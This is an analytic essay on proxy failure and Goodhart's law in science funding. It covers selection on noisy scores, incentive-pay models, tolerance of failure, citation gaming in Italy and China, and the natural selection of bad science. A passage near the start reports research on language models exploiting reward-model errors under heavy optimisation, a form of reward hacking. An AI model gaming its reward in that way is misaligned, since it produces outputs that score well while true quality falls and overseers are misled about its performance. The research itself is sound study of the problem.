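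Thin tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value is normally distributed and most scores are exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average. The scores of the middling candidates, who are closer to the average, contain normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Almost no candidate has a true value of 6, but a lucky middling candidate can score 6, so a high enough threshold selects almost only lucky middling candidates. Kwa and colleagues are right that exceptional candidates lose out, but they say the average true value of those selected approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because the better middling candidates need less luck.

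Dependence between errors and quality may also explain why Gao and colleagues found that training language models too hard against reward models made true quality fall. Developers often train a language model on a reward model's predictions of human ratings, as in the summarising experiment, and penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues later proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The language model could then behave normally nearly all the time, occasionally produce something the reward model vastly overrates, and reach any average score with almost no penalty. But when they sampled scores from two open reward models, the tails looked mostly light, though one result was ambiguous. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality could not have caused the fall that Gao and colleagues found, so Kwa and colleagues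 suspect that the errors depend on quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed: the selected share should be no smaller than √(1/r² − 1). With r at 0.9, the research funder should accept at least about half of all candidates. With r at 0.99 it can go down to 14%, and selecting only the top 1% would require an r of 0.99995. This is much too strict as general advice. With r at 0.5 the rule would rule out any selection, although under normal distributions the top 1% would be far better than average. In one of their own examples, where true value was also heavy-tailed, the harm began only when they selected about one candidate in four million, while the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

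The option that scores highest on a measure can do poorly on the goal, even when the two are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this with a toy model of a recommender system that influences what its users like. They scored 100,000 versions of the system with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content would be. Across all versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best version scored about 56,500 on the goal, while the version with the highest measured score reached only 986 on the goal.

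So the right amount of selection depends on the errors, but a funder with an unclear objective sees only the scores. If the scores have light tails, the errors probably do too, since heavy tails in the errors and in the true values would otherwise have to cancel out. Heavy-tailed scores are harder to interpret. Citation counts, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention as a proxy for being a good scientist, are heavily skewed, with a few papers collecting an enormous number. A funder cannot tell from the counts alone whether those papers are really worth thousands of ordinary ones, in which case funders should pursue them, or whether fashion has inflated their counts, in which case pursuing them achieves little.

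### Is failure built into proxies?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that a single process underlies teaching to the test, drug addiction and the peacock's tail. The dead rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty on rats and later accepted tails as proof. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began breeding rats for the money.

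In their general account, a "regulator" has a goal and rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. Neither has to be a person. For example, the brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of value, and an addictive drug raises that signal directly, so the habit of taking the drug grows stronger while the user's life gets worse. Regulators use proxies because they cannot observe their goals directly or predict every consequence of what agents do, but still have to rank the options.

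John and colleagues propose that pressure towards "proxy failure" arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal. Agents then shift towards those ways, which often take fewer resources. The ageing programme meets both conditions, because laboratories lose their grants without six papers and can produce papers without understanding anything new. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to be at greater risk, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

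John and colleagues call proxy failure "an inherent risk" in their subtitle, which is weaker than saying every proxy must fail. A proxy diverges from its goal only if nothing counteracts the pressure, and even then it may fail only partly. A company whose sales department fakes its revenue may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to stop the faking. Likewise, a peacock with too large a tail gets eaten. They think failure can last longest in human institutions that face few such constraints. A funding agency with an unclear objective is one such institution, since it does not go bankrupt when its grants stop producing understanding.

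Braganza, one of John's co-authors, had earlier simulated people who compete on a proxy but also care about the goal. The simulation represents the link between proxy and goal as an angle. At 0 degrees, work done purely for the proxy serves the goal perfectly. At 60 degrees it is half as useful, at 90 degrees it contributes nothing, and beyond that it harms the goal. In most runs the system didn't collapse but settled at a stable level of corruption, which depended on how much of the goal the proxy captured and how strongly people wanted to do their jobs well. The simulation shows that partial failure is possible, but not how much of it to expect in any real field.

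The most useful objection to the theory is that a proxy may keep working when everyone involved has this motive to do the job well. In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, Bruce Burns of the University of Sydney compares proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. Doctors can sort heart-attack patients using at most three yes-or-no questions. This rule is a proxy, and the body is complex, but the rule doesn't get worse with use because doctors and hospitals both want the patients to live. Burns argues that rat tails might have worked reasonably well in Hanoi if residents had cared as much about getting rid of rats as the officials did. On this view, the problem is the conflict between people's goals, and a better proxy may not solve it.

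Burns is right that shared goals reduce adversarial failure, and John and colleagues largely agree. But noise and extrapolation can make a measure fail even when nobody's goals conflict. The heart-attack rule could fail on patients unlike those its designers studied, however much the doctors cared. Selection can also do damage, because a funder that keeps choosing laboratories with high counts will fill the field with people whose habits produce high counts, whatever their motives. There is some evidence of this from universities. Shared motives help only partly when the objective is unclear, since two biologists may both sincerely want to understand ageing and still disagree about whether a paper has helped.

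The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, in another commentary, blames the goals. He argues that no single standard can translate an abstract goal such as justice, and that institutions can survive for centuries on an "illusion of accomplishment". His example is that churches last even though observing the rites does not make people holy. If he is right, a research programme could survive indefinitely without producing any understanding, so its survival would be poor evidence that its metrics work. John and colleagues reply that he goes too far in blaming the goals, because a proxy for a worthwhile goal can be improved even if the goal is never fully attainable.

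In their reply to critics, John and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of proxy failure. In open failure, the proxy was poor from the start, and in closed failure, it got worse because people optimised it. The two can need opposite responses. Relying more on a proxy that was always poor may still bring some benefit, as with the weak metric in the table of proposals, but relying more on one that people are already gaming tends to make it worse. A funder that has never been able to estimate r cannot tell from its scores whether r was always 0.2 or has fallen to that from 0.5, so it does not know which response it needs.

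## How strongly to reward a measure of an uncertain goal

A funder has to decide how much should depend on its metric, even if it cannot tell how good the metric is. The ageing foundation could base renewals entirely on the paper count, give the count a small weight, or ignore the count and pay every laboratory a fixed sum. Economists study this choice in principal-agent theory, in which a "principal" (here the foundation) pays an "agent" (the laboratory) for work that the principal cannot fully observe.

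### Paying for one task out of two

In most older models of incentive pay, the agent had a single task, and the main drawback of such pay was that it made the agent's income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. They began with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill pupils on whatever the exam tested.

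The same thing could happen to a scientist who divides their time between writing papers, which the foundation counts, and slow experiments, which it cannot measure. If the scientist doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a little more writing is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × k

B₁ is the value to the foundation of an extra hour of writing, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of experiments, and k is the number of hours of experiments the scientist gives up for each extra hour of writing. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 0.25, a quarter of the writing's value. If k rises to 0.8, the result is negative, and the foundation should not reward papers at all, even though papers are valuable and it can count them perfectly. If writing made experiments easier, k would be negative and the foundation should reward papers more.

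Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus for measured performance can be zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed, because an hour of care is just as tiring and earns nothing. With only a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer one to the other and will divide the time as the homeowner asks.

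Some business practices fit the model. At the time, the owner of a franchised burger restaurant typically kept at least 90% of sales, while the manager of an almost identical restaurant owned by the chain typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that the franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, while a manager with a sales bonus would have no such reason. Other theories might also explain the difference.

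For research, the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that people will do a reasonable amount of work without incentive pay, which seems fair for most scientists. The second, which is less safe, is that whoever funds the work can describe what they want even if they cannot measure it. The homeowner knows what care is and can ask for it, but a foundation that cannot say what it would mean to understand ageing cannot give a similar instruction, so a fixed grant leaves the laboratory to choose the direction of the work.

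Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating the tasks, so that one person does the measurable ones under strong incentives and someone else does the rest. The foundation could pay a sequencing centre per sample and pay its own biologists a salary. This remains useful when the programme's overall objective is unclear, because only the sequencing needs a clear objective.

### A formula for the strength of the reward

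Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk is how much luck moves the measure. Distortion is how much the measure encourages a different mix of work from the one that would serve the goal. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, surveys models that leave out the agent's risk aversion, including models of "get what you pay for" problems. This omission makes it easy to calculate how much distortion alone should weaken a reward.

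Suppose a researcher does two kinds of work, in amounts a₁ and a₂.

- The value of the work is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, so f records how much each kind contributes to the goal.
- The metric is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, so g records how much each kind raises the score.
- The effort costs the researcher ½(a₁² + a₂²), which means that each further unit is harder than the last.
- The researcher receives a salary plus b for every point on the metric.

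One more unit of the first kind of work earns the researcher b × g₁ and costs a₁, so the researcher stops where the two are equal. The same holds for the second kind, so a = bg, which does not depend on the goal, f. A researcher who cares only about pay works in the direction the metric rewards, and b determines how hard.

The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. (The salary only divides the surplus between funder and researcher.) Substituting a = bg gives:

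surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

This is largest when:

b = (f·g) / (g·g)

If θ is the angle between f and g, the best b is proportional to cos θ, and it produces cos² θ times the surplus that a researcher who pursued the goal perfectly would produce. The funder should therefore pay nothing at 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, it should pay half as much per point as it would for an undistorted metric of the same size, and it will get a quarter of the possible surplus.

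If a metric counts only the first kind of work, g = (1,0), and both kinds contribute equally to the goal, f = (1,1), the best b is 1. The researcher then does one unit of the first kind and none of the second, for a value of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.5. A perfectly directed researcher would do one unit of each, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. The metric loses half of the possible surplus, but it is still much better than paying only a salary, because the researcher would then do nothing.

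### When the funder is unsure of the goal

Suppose the foundation does not know f but thinks (1,1) and (−0.5,1) are equally likely. In the second case the counted work does harm, perhaps because the extra papers fill the literature with unreliable results. The average of f·g is 0.25, so the best b falls from 1 to 0.25.

| Pay per point (b) | Surplus if f = (1,1) | Surplus if f = (−0.5,1) | Expected surplus |
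|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

A foundation that kept b at 1 would do worse than one that offered no reward. In this model, the same is true of any b more than twice its best value, because the benefit of a stronger reward grows in proportion to b while the cost of the effort grows with the square of b.

Uncertainty alone does not justify weaker rewards here. If f were equally likely to be (1.5,1) or (0.5,1), the best b would still be 1, because only the average f matters. The reward has to fall in the first example because the counted work is harmful under one of the possible goals. A funder who wants to weaken the reward because the goal is unclear therefore needs a further reason, such as a real chance that the counted work is harmful.

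The foundation can also gain a lot by learning more about the goal before it chooses a reward. If it knew which f was true, it could set b at 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an expected surplus of 0.25. That is eight times the expected surplus from the best b it could choose without knowing f.

The model leaves out several things that would lower the best b. If the metric is noisy and researchers dislike risk, the funder has to compensate them for bearing it, which adds a term to the formula's denominator and so reduces the best b. The model also assumes that doing more of one kind of work doesn't make the other any harder, so it leaves out Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern that rewarding one kind draws effort away from the other.

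The most important omission is that researchers often understand the goal better than their funder. Suppose the researcher knows f, though the foundation doesn't, and cares about the goal half as much as the foundation does. With no reward for the metric, the researcher does half a unit of each kind of work if f is (1,1), but only half a unit of the second kind and none of the first if f is (−0.5,1). The expected surplus is 0.56, about 18 times what the best reward achieved with a researcher who cared only about pay. Setting b at 0.25 raises the surplus slightly, to 0.61, because a researcher who knows that the counted work is harmful still won't do it at that rate. At higher rates, the researcher starts to do harmful work for the money.

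So the case for weak rewards depends largely on what researchers know and want. It is strong for experienced biologists who can tell a promising lead from a publishable one. It is weaker if nobody yet has the concepts to judge the work, since then the researcher doesn't know f either. If people disagree about the goal, the researcher's f may differ from the funder's, in which case paying a salary means funding the researcher's view of the goal.

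### Tolerating early failure

A strong reward can also discourage people from trying anything new. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an agent who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The agent can use a conventional method, whose chance of success is known, or a new one that initially looks less likely to succeed. One success with the new method would make it look better than the conventional one, so part of the reason to try it early is to learn whether it is better.

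Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned this model into a two-period game about prospecting for gold. One mountain yields 100 nuggets half the time. A second is either rich, yielding 100 nuggets every time, or empty. If the second mountain has a 35% chance of being rich, a player can expect 100 nuggets from staying on the first mountain for both periods, and 102.5 from starting on the second and moving to the first if they find no gold.

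Exploring is therefore slightly better for whoever owns the gold. But exploring costs the player about 0.68 nuggets more in expected effort, and a player who receives 10% of all the gold gains only 0.25 nuggets from the better result. If the player instead receives 10% of the second period's gold and nothing for the first, exploring raises expected pay from 5 nuggets to 6.75, which easily covers the extra effort. Thirty people played under each scheme. Nine explored when pay depended on both periods, and 24 when it depended only on the second. Under a fixed wage, 25 did no prospecting in the first period.

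Manso works out the cheapest contract that gets an agent to explore a new method. The contract rewards later success but pays nothing for early success, which is more likely to come from the conventional method. An agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may even pay for an early failure, because failing is then the best evidence that the agent tried it. The principal also has to commit to the whole plan at the start, because encouraging exploration with one-period contracts costs more and can be impossible. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of such a commitment.

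Rewarding failure also creates a metric. Manso reports that Bank of America set a target failure rate of 30% for a team that tested new services. In the first year the team's failure rate was only 10%, and its leader said the team would lose its acceptance in the bank if it had too many failures. A less conscientious team could have hit the target by running careless experiments.

Ederer and Manso's main experiment used a more complicated task. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, colour, and amounts of lemon and sugar, with more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best strategy was to sell outside a school, but a player who moved there had to change several other choices before the move raised profits. The experimenters randomly assigned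 participants to different pay schemes, and the three main groups did as follows.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Selling at the school in the last round | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | About 60% | 102 francs |
| Half of profits in all 20 rounds | 46 | About 40% | 96 francs |
| Half of profits in the last 10 rounds | 47 | About 80% | 111 francs |

Participants paid a share of all profits mostly fine-tuned the old manager's recipe. Those paid a fixed wage explored more but less systematically. Of these, 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. This delayed reward produced the highest profits, even though it paid participants less on average. When Ederer and Manso kept the delayed reward but threatened to end the game after round 10 for anyone with low profits, only 45% of those who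 continued past that round finished at the school. Promising a payment to anyone cut off early raised this to 65%.

Participants might also have taken the pay scheme as a hint about whether exploring was worthwhile. To test this, the experimenters showed another 70 people both the full profit share and the delayed one, then assigned each person a scheme by rolling a die. The gap remained: 69% of those on the delayed share finished at the school, compared with 39% of those on the full share.

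This is good evidence that the timing of a reward affects how people search, at least for an hour in a laboratory. It is poorer evidence about unclear objectives, because every player knew that the aim was profit and saw the exact figure after each round, and the designers had made sure there was something better to find. Tolerance is wasteful when exploring has little promise. In the gold game, when the second mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, the owner earned about 76 nuggets with an ordinary share of the gold and about 59 with the tolerant scheme.

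Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, tolerates early failure and judges its biologists over long periods. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, gave its grantees short review cycles and predefined deliverables, and was unforgiving of failure at renewal. They compared how the two groups' work changed over time, giving more weight to government-funded scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators. They found that the Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and that changes in the direction of their research suggested they were exploring new questions.

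The study is closer to the ageing foundation's problem than the lemonade stand is, but it cannot isolate the effect of tolerance. Howard Hughes chose its investigators, and its selectors may have noticed promise that was not visible in publication records. Ederer and Manso warn that studies using naturally occurring data are open to this kind of criticism. The two funders also differed in several ways, so longer reviews might have mattered more than forgiveness, or the freedom to change direction more than either. And the study measured impact by citations, which a prestigious appointment may attract by itself. The result supports longer and more forgiving grants, but it is weaker evidence for a funder that doubts whether citations track understanding.

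Manso's theory applies best to objectives that are clear but take a long time to reach, such as developing a drug that adds healthy years of life, provided the result arrives while someone can still reward it. If people disagree about the objective, delaying the reward leaves that disagreement to be settled later. A long horizon still protects a laboratory that spends two years on an idea without publishing, but someone must judge at the end whether that time was well spent.

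### Making a measure harder to game

A funder can also change how the metric works without changing the strength of the reward. *Building less-flawed metrics* assesses several ways to do this, including secrecy, randomisation, using multiple metrics, and choosing the criteria after the work is finished.

Secrecy works in exams because students can prepare without seeing the questions, as long as they know what the subject is. The foundation could likewise tell laboratories to study ageing without revealing how it will judge them. But *Building less-flawed metrics* acknowledges that secrecy fails to motivate people who don't understand the goal. If the objective is contested, laboratories will try to guess the foundation's tastes. Secrecy also wears off as people see who gets rewarded, so it suits a single round of grants better than a permanent programme.

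Randomisation keeps the list of metrics public but leaves their weights to chance. A laboratory that doesn't know whether papers, shared data or replications will count most has less reason to put all its effort into one of them. This works even if nobody understands the goal. But random weights can only spread effort across the listed metrics, and they may give the least useful one the largest weight. Researchers may also find it unfair to lose a grant because of a random draw.

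Using several metrics can help more, and a funder can use the formula to choose them. In the uncertain example, the value of the first kind of work depended on which of the two possible goals was right, but the second kind was equally valuable under both. If the foundation could measure the second kind and pay 1 per point for it, while still paying 0.25 for the first, the expected surplus would rise from 0.03 to 0.53. A funder unsure of its goal can therefore look for work that would be valuable on every serious view of that goal, and reward that work most. In ageing research, this might mean careful data on how healthy animals age, which rival theorists all need.

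More metrics do not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. *Building less-flawed metrics* points out that testing pupils in extra subjects does nothing about cheating on tests. The funder also has to know enough to list the serious views of what the goal is. If nobody has formed the right concept, all the metrics may miss the same thing, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

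Choosing criteria after the work is done lets an evaluator ignore a metric that people have obviously gamed. It suits work that people can recognise as good but could not have specified in advance. But it gives the evaluator a lot of power, and invites favouritism or a search for criteria that justify a decision already made. *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests publishing the possible criteria beforehand and allowing the evaluator only to drop some of them or change their weights. This limits abuse, though it also rules out rewarding a kind of discovery that nobody thought to list. Choosing criteria afterwards doesn't help with hard-to-supervise work, where the evaluator's judgment is systematically wrong.

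Two simpler remedies require less knowledge of the goal. One is to reward people for reaching a modest standard and offer nothing for exceeding it, which limits how hard anyone tries to improve the metric. This has side effects too. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. The other remedy is to keep the measure but attach no reward to it. The foundation could ask a laboratory with an unusually low paper count what had happened, and offer help if something had gone wrong, without letting the count affect renewal. It is difficult to keep a measure free of rewards, however. Experts designed Britain's phonics check for six-year-olds to find children at risk of reading problems, but it soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

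## Gaming, selection and substitution in academic science

Suppose the ageing foundation rewards paper counts for ten years, and its laboratories end up publishing twice as many papers. This could be gaming, where scientists learn to split their studies, knowing that this adds nothing to anyone's understanding of ageing. It could be selection, where no scientist changes anything, but the laboratories whose ordinary methods yield more papers win the grants and train the next generation. It could also be substitution, where scientists come to believe that publishing a lot is what makes a laboratory good. The scientists may also have done more good research. The total alone doesn't show which of these happened, but other evidence can help.

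| | What changes | Where it should show | If the reward ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | What people do, but not what they value | Soon after the rule changes, mostly among people who need the points | People stop |
| Selection | Who is in the field, and whose methods they learned | Slowly, as newcomers replace those who leave | The methods last until other people replace their users |
| Substitution | What people value | In choices that earn no reward, and in how people describe good work | People carry on |

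### Gaming in Italy and China

Over the past century, papers have changed in ways consistent with researchers trying to raise their publication and citation counts. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and concluded that Goodhart's law was at work. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000. The share of papers that cite earlier work by one of their own authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014.

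Gaming would produce all of these trends, but they also have innocent explanations. Papers with at least five references had 1.41 authors on average in 1900 and 4.51 in 2014. If every author gets full credit for a paper, longer author lists raise researchers' publication counts even when nobody writes more than before. Researchers may be adding authors to collect credit, or modern experiments may need larger teams. The study has no comparison group of researchers unaffected by the metrics. If gaming had produced a great many worthless papers, the share that nobody cites within five years should have risen. It fell, although longer reference lists might explain this.

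Italy offers a better test because its rules changed at a known time. After a reform in 2010, anyone seeking a university post or promotion first needed a national qualification. Candidates in the sciences had to pass thresholds on two of three measures: number of articles, number of citations (including self-citations) and h-index. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the post.

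*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) measures each country's "inwardness", the share of its citations that come from the country itself. This captures self-citation and "citation clubs", whose members agree to cite one another. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.82 percentage points, not far from the average of 1.24 for the G10 group of rich countries. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.29 points, against an average of 3.98, and Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 research fields. The acceleration starts slightly before the rules do, but the rules could still have caused it, because a citation made in 2012 counts towards the year of the paper it cites.

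International collaboration also raises inwardness, but Italy's collaboration had not grown by an unusual amount. Baccini and colleagues admit that they cannot directly disprove another explanation, that Italian researchers moved into narrower specialities. But it would be strange for that to happen across most fields in one country just as the rules changed. They also cite a study of four Italian research areas by Seeber and colleagues, which found that self-citation rose significantly among scientists who still had to pass the thresholds. This is the most direct evidence of gaming, because neither selection nor substitution gives a reason to expect a rise among those scientists in particular.

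D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, replied that Italy's leading scientists behave normally. Most of the 2,303 Italians among the world's 106,368 most-cited scientists in 2017 cited themselves about as often as their German, French and Japanese counterparts. But even in this group, 2.08% of the Italians cited themselves more often than others cited them, compared with 0.21% to 0.56% in the five other countries studied. D'Antuono and Ciavarella suggest that any problem lies mostly with less-cited researchers. Gaming should appear among those researchers, since highly cited scientists have little trouble meeting the thresholds. They also credit the evaluations with putting more Italians on the list, but the list ranks people by citations, and the new rules had given Italians a reason to raise their citation counts.

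Chinese universities paid researchers directly for publishing papers. Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 bonus policies from 100 universities for *Publish or impoverish* (2017). Bonuses ranged from $30 to $165,000 per paper. The average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, several times what an average professor earned in a year. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and, between 2004 and 2009, collected more than half of the university's bonus money. The professor's laboratory looked for new crystal structures and sent them all to that journal because this paid better than long-term projects.

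Nothing in this account suggests that the structures were wrong. The bonuses seem to have encouraged many small findings in place of slower work, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. It is less clear how much bonuses raised China's total output. Between 1995 and 2013, its papers in international journals increased nearly 18-fold, but its research spending rose about 34-fold, and Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities with larger bonuses published more.

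In February 2020 the Chinese government ordered institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and to stop hiring or promoting researchers solely on their paper or citation counts (Nature Index, *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020). Output kept growing, which suggests that bonuses were not the main cause of the growth. Shu, Liu and Larivière counted a record 590,649 internationally indexed papers in 2020 (*China's Research Evaluation Reform*, 2022). Figures from another database in *The Securitization of Science* (2026) show annual output more than doubling, from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025.

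The bonuses may still have had an effect, because the ban was a poor test. Much of the work published in 2020 probably began before the order. Some universities replaced the cash with points that they converted into salary at the end of the year. The ministries left the details to the provinces, and none of the 16 provincial departments that issued their own documents named an alternative measure. Officials wanted more peer review, but Shu and colleagues note that many Chinese scholars thought the old indicators were fairer, because personal connections and seniority could sway reviewers.

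### Are experts better judges?

Expert judgement is noisy even where connections matter less. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Expert judgement is also expensive. Britain has used expert panels to assess its universities' research since 1986, and the 2014 round cost an estimated £246 million, most of it spent on preparing submissions. Kenna, Mryglod and Berche (2017), in *A scientists' view of scientometrics*, examined whether metrics could reproduce the panels' ratings at lower cost. They compared a department's citations per researcher, adjusted for its field, with the ratings that panels gave its publications in 2008. The match was poor in every discipline. Even in chemistry, where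 it was among the closest, the correlation was only about 0.6. Predictions for the 2014 round based on departments' h-indices were "wildly off the mark". Kenna and colleagues conclude that current metrics should not replace the panels.

That conclusion assumes the panels are right. If the panel ratings and the citation scores each had a correlation of 0.77 with true quality, and their errors were unrelated, they would correlate with each other at about 0.6 and neither would be the better guide. Traag and Waltman, who analysed the 2014 round in 2019, argued that the agreement between metrics and panels should be compared with how well two panels would agree with each other. Kenna and colleagues found that metrics agreed more closely with panels when they compared departments' totals instead of averages, at least for large groups in some disciplines. But some of that agreement comes from size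 alone, since a department with twice as many people tends to have twice the total on any measure.

Even a high correlation between citation counts and the 2008 ratings would not show that the counts stay reliable when people have a strong reason to inflate them. Citation counts had no official role in those ratings, so universities had less reason to inflate them than Italian job candidates later had.

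Researchers also dispute whether paying for papers lowers their quality. In the 1990s Australia began to base part of its university funding on publication counts. Linda Butler argued in 2003 that universities had responded with more papers of lower impact, and the case became a standard warning. In 2017 van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated the analysis over a longer period and concluded that Butler was wrong, because Australia's output and citation impact had both risen after the change. Their study is a good reason to stop citing Australia as a clear failure. But both sides judged quality largely by citations, so neither could show whether the research had improved understanding.

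### Selection without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, used a simulation to show that a field's methods can get worse even if every scientist is honest and none of them responds to incentives. The field has 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, meaning rigour, between 1 and 100. In the basic version, every round of the simulation works as follows:

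1. A laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort), so careful laboratories start fewer studies.
2. It tests a new hypothesis, and one hypothesis in ten is true.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the laboratory gets a positive result with probability W, which starts at 0.8. If it is false, the probability is W / (1 + (1 − W) × effort), so greater effort produces fewer false positives.
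4. The laboratory publishes every positive result and no negative ones, and each paper earns a point.
5. One laboratory closes, the oldest of ten picked at random. From another random ten, the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with small random changes.

The formulas give the following figures for a careful laboratory and a hasty one, both with W at 0.8.

| | Careful (effort 75) | Hasty (effort 15) |
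|---|---|---|
| Studies started in 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False hypotheses that look true | 5% | 20% |
| Papers published in 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those papers that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much, so its methods spread. When Smaldino and McElreath held W fixed and let effort change over many generations, effort fell until most published findings were false. At the minimum effort of 1, the formulas imply that 88% of published findings would be false.

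Replication slowed this decline without stopping it. In one version, Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories publish repeats of earlier studies for half a point each, and took away 100 points from any laboratory whose original result failed to replicate. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when they forced half of all studies to be replications. In a simpler comparison, careful laboratories could do better on average with enough replication, but the highest scores still went to hasty laboratories whose errors nobody had caught. This may explain the collapse, because only the highest-scoring of ten laboratories reproduces, which gives those few hasty laboratories a large influence.

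The result depends on several assumptions. If journals published negative results on equal terms with positive ones, the hasty laboratory would still publish more, but only 22% more, because its only gain would come from starting more studies. This advantage would help it less if hiring committees judged the work and ignored the number of papers. The model also assumes that effort never helps a laboratory discover anything. W is the same at every level of effort, so the hasty laboratory publishes slightly more true findings than the careful one (6.1 in 100 rounds against 5.0), and the harm comes from the false findings it publishes alongside them.

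Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed that last assumption by letting effort improve the choice of hypothesis. With minimum effort, 1% of a laboratory's hypotheses are true, and the share rises towards 25% as effort increases. This creates a second stable outcome, in which laboratories stay careful because reducing effort would lead them to test worse hypotheses and publish less. The bad outcome remains possible, so a field's starting point matters. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort did not help, because effort then no longer improved their chances of publishing.

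The good outcome may be harder to reach in fields with unclear objectives. To choose better hypotheses, a laboratory needs some theory of what is likely to be true. Early investigators of heat lacked the right concepts, so they had a poor basis for choosing. Both models also assume that every hypothesis is either true or false. A field could avoid the false findings in these simulations and still accumulate true ones that don't matter.

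The evidence that selection has happened in real science is weaker than the theory. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study which found that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research agency, had an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This is consistent with hiring for output but could also reflect a general rise in publication. Smaldino and McElreath also gathered 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small but real effect, and this had not improved despite decades of complaints. Selection could explain this, but scientists might also knowingly run small, cheap studies or misunderstand statistics. Methods also get steadily worse in the simulation, whereas the real studies stayed about equally poor at detecting small effects. A more direct test would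 check whether the laboratories whose students got the most academic posts had used weaker methods than the rest.

### Taking the measure for the goal

Accounting researchers say that people "surrogate" when they start to treat a measure as if it were the thing measured. Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied this in experiments where participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. *Lost in Translation* (2012) reports that participants surrogated more when their pay depended on one measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. Participants did so even when surrogating could not increase their pay, so gaming cannot explain the result. A 2013 paper by Choi and colleagues found that participants who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less.

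The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related process as "value capture". Someone with rich or subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and starts making decisions by that version instead. A biologist might start out curious about why animals age and end up choosing projects by their likely citations. Surrogation may be only a mistake, which the biologist would correct if a colleague pointed it out, whereas a biologist whose values have been captured may see nothing to correct. Nguyen objects that institutions design such numbers to be the same for everyone, so people who adopt them give up the chance to fit their values to their own lives.

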